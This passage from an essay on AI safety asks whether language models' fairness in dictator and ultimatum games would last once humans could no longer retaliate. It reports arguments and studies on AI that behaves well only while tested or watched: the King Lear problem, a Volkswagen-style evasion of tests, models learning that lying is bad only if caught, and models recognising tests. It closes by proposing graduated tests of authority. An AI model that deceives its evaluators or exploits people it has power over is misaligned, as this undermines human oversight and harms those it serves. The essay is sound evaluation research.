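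Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on human nature. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, he asks whether an AI that behaves well under human control would still do so once it had power. He calls this the King Lear problem, after the king whose daughters flattered him until he had given them his kingdom. He compares it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars limited their emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators could also test those cars on the road, but nobody should test an AI by giving it a real chance to disempower humanity.

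Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use an analogy in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to their book on superintelligence. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job. A dictator game in a prompt resembles Bob's trial because the model has power over the recipient, but other people still have power over the model.

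Neither analogy needs the premise that human restraint depends on the threat of punishment. If people turned out to be kind even when nobody could punish them, the argument from human writing would weaken, but developers would still be unable to test a system under the conditions that matter most.

### How far retaliation explains human restraint

The experiments on people support the claim that fear of retaliation restrains them, since Fehr and Gächter's free-riders gave much more under threat of punishment. They don't support the stronger claim that only this fear restrains people, because players in dictator games still share with strangers who cannot retaliate. A model that copied people closely would therefore often share with recipients who could not punish it.

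This gives limited comfort, because about 36% of dictators give nothing. A model that imitated one randomly chosen person would keep everything about a third of the time. The ordinary dictator game also tests only whether a player will share a windfall. People who worry about powerful AI are more concerned that it will take what others already have, which the game doesn't test, since a person who keeps a windfall may still refuse to steal.

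In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like the brain, traces human kindness to innate social drives, including one he calls "Approval Reward". If he is right, people can restrain themselves without calculating the risk of retaliation each time. Someone who wants approval may treat others well even when they can't punish her, though perhaps less well when nobody will ever know.

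A comment under *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard* says autocracies and monarchies suggest that giving unconstrained power to someone with average human ethics usually ends badly. This evidence is relevant, but autocrats aren't a random sample of people. Many fought for power, which favors the ruthless. Most also had rivals who could overthrow them, so some of their cruelty may have come from fear of retaliation rather than impunity.

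### What training leaves in the model

Human writing contains both decent behavior and reasoning about how it serves self-interest, and a model can learn both. Chan and colleagues found signs of this in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. A single instruction to act as a game theorist led the largest instruction-tuned model to choose fewer equal splits in the dictator game and cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma. Personas described as wise, altruistic or tough but fair hardly changed its usual choices. The gap between the game theorist's choices and those of the other personas grew with each successive version of the model.

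The researchers also had text-davinci-003 advise a character in 36 short dialogues. Its first recommendation was cooperative in 29 of them, and it often appealed to goodwill, reputation and the value of a good relationship. Reputation and relationships are strategic reasons if they matter only for what happens later. Yet in a separate test, GPT-3 models' choices didn't differ significantly between interactions they were told would happen once and ones they were told would repeat indefinitely. The models seem to have learned the cooperative answer and its usual justification without the answer depending on the justification. If so, they might keep cooperating when people can no longer retaliate, because their cooperation never depended on the threat of retaliation.

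Byrnes accepts that imitation has this benefit but expects it to disappear. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that an AI can accomplish difficult things either by imitating skilled people, who mostly aren't ruthless, or by searching for whatever actions bring about the outcome it wants. Byrnes thinks today's language models rely almost entirely on imitation, but that an AI would have to search to go far beyond human knowledge. He expects such a search to turn up loopholes, so that a rule that lying is bad becomes a rule that "it's bad to get caught lying". Strategic fairness is similar, because a strategic player is fair only to avoid refusal or punishment.

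A commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that people also search for ways to get what they want, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A model that starts from human imitation might keep human-like goals as it learns to search. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* goes further, claiming that a superintelligence descended from language models would carry the deep structure of human values. It predicts that the greater danger will come earlier, from people who use narrower AI to concentrate power.

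The games provide little evidence on this disagreement. Li and Shirado's reasoning models gave less as dictators than ordinary models, as Byrnes would expect, but they all still gave a substantial share. Training a model to reason before it answers is a modest step compared with the open-ended search Byrnes has in mind, so we can't infer from these results how far giving would fall with that kind of search.

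The premise that models simply copy people is also weak because their later training as assistants may make them fairer than people are on average. This training may explain why many models give even splits as dictators and why Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round. Chan and colleagues found that larger models chose fair options more often among instruction-tuned GPT-3 models, but found no clear trend with size among models without that training. Large differences between generations of the same company's models also suggest that training choices matter.

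It is less clear what this training instills. Karnofsky describes a developer who changes a model's training and then sees less deception. The model may have become more honest, better at hiding deception, or better at judging when someone would catch it. A rise in fair offers after training has the same three possible explanations. For the simple models in these studies, a learned habit of answering "50" is more plausible than concealment, but for a more capable system, all three explanations would remain possible.

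*Why Aligning an LLM is Hard* proposes to change the first stage of training instead. Developers would add perhaps a trillion tokens of artificial text about two kinds of beings: people, who want something in return for cooperating, and AIs, which want only what is good for people. If this worked, the AI would give a person all 100 dollars as dictator and accept any offer from a person as responder. An even split, which looks like a good result in most of the experiments, would suggest that the AI wanted something for itself.

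### Whether a learned value would last

A model could be intrinsically fair now and still change later. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares argues that human kindness is one of several ways to win allies, along with a reputation for honesty and a mind that others can easily read. An AI that noticed this might decide, on reflection, that it should follow game theory and replace its kindness with something else that serves the same purpose. Soares adds that power corrupts people, and that a different kind of power might corrupt an AI in ways nobody thought to guard against.

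Soares also presents the view he rejects, that training among other agents might favor an AI that really cares about its partners. On this view, people are good at detecting those who make deals without caring about their partners, and those who don't care do worse as a result. Retaliation could then produce intrinsic fairness, because the threat would shape the motive during training and the motive could persist without the threat, as it seems to in people who give money to anonymous strangers.

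In a reply to *Niceness is unnatural*, one commenter argues that an agent that already values altruism, and endorses valuing it, would try to avoid foreseeable changes that would remove that value. This seems right if the value is settled, because losing its concern for others would be bad by the agent's own standards. The commenter agrees with Soares that it is difficult to get a value to that point. If a model gives different amounts when the unit of money changes, its altruism is probably not yet settled in this way.

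*Truth and Advantage*, a response to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, describes how a system's behavior could change without any hidden motive. A system may behave well because it doesn't yet know some fact, then act differently once it is capable enough to work the fact out. In the inequality, its estimate of *G* or *p* changes while *m* stays the same. Even if a developer could confirm that the system wasn't waiting for oversight to end, this kind of change would still be possible.

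### Measuring cooperation before deployment

Chan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that societies measure how well language models handle cooperation problems before delegating resources and decisions to them. The researchers wanted varied, lifelike scenarios whose incentives were known exactly, but these two aims conflicted. They rejected 34 of 80 prisoner's dilemmas written by paid workers, often because the story described a different game. They also discarded 71% of 400 dictator and ultimatum scenarios written by a language model, and the most common fault was that the proposer had no authority to divide the item.

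The scenarios were also hard to check. When the researchers reviewed 20 prisoner's dilemmas themselves, they disagreed with the hired raters' majority answers in 85% of them. This matters for any test of strategic fairness, because a realistic story can easily give the weaker party a way to retaliate that the researcher didn't intend, such as complaining to a friend or a boss. A fair choice in that story would be weak evidence of how the model treats people who can't retaliate.

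They presented their results as suggestive, not conclusive, evidence of how a model would act in real use, partly because a 2019 study by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found that people's choices in economic games poorly explain their behavior outside the laboratory. The link could be closer for some uses of language models. A chatbot that advises two business partners on dividing a profit reads a description and writes a recommendation, much as it does in an experiment. But an agent that manages a budget for weeks, with passwords and the ability to move money, faces a very different task from dividing 100 dollars in a single reply.

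The researchers recommended building an environment in which a model acts instead of giving advice. Affonso's 2026 study covered many more models and games, but the models still made choices for points in a prompt. The study is therefore more informative about how models play games than about how they would use authority.

Even a test with realistic tasks would tell developers more when a system fails than when it passes. Suppose half of all systems would exploit people who couldn't retaliate, and a test catches 40% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. A system that fails then has an 80% chance of being exploitative, and one that passes still has a 40% chance. If exploitative systems get better at recognizing tests and the test catches only 10% of them, the chance is 50% whether a system passes or fails. Systems sometimes behave differently when they believe nobody is observing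 them, so developers can't assume a test will keep catching the same share of exploitative ones.

Researchers could try to convince a model that it has escaped human control. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system fooled this way is less capable than the one people need to worry about, and that being told about a weapon differs from having built one and knowing that it works. Their objection is stronger against treating a single deception as proof of safety than against a series of smaller tests, in which a developer keeps the model unchanged and gradually gives it more authority over resources that another agent needs. At each level, the other agent could appeal to a human supervisor in half of the runs. If the model treated the agent equally well with and without the possibility of appeal as the stakes rose, its fairness would be less likely to depend on the supervisor. If it began to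 take more only when no appeal was possible, the developer would learn this while people could still take the authority back.
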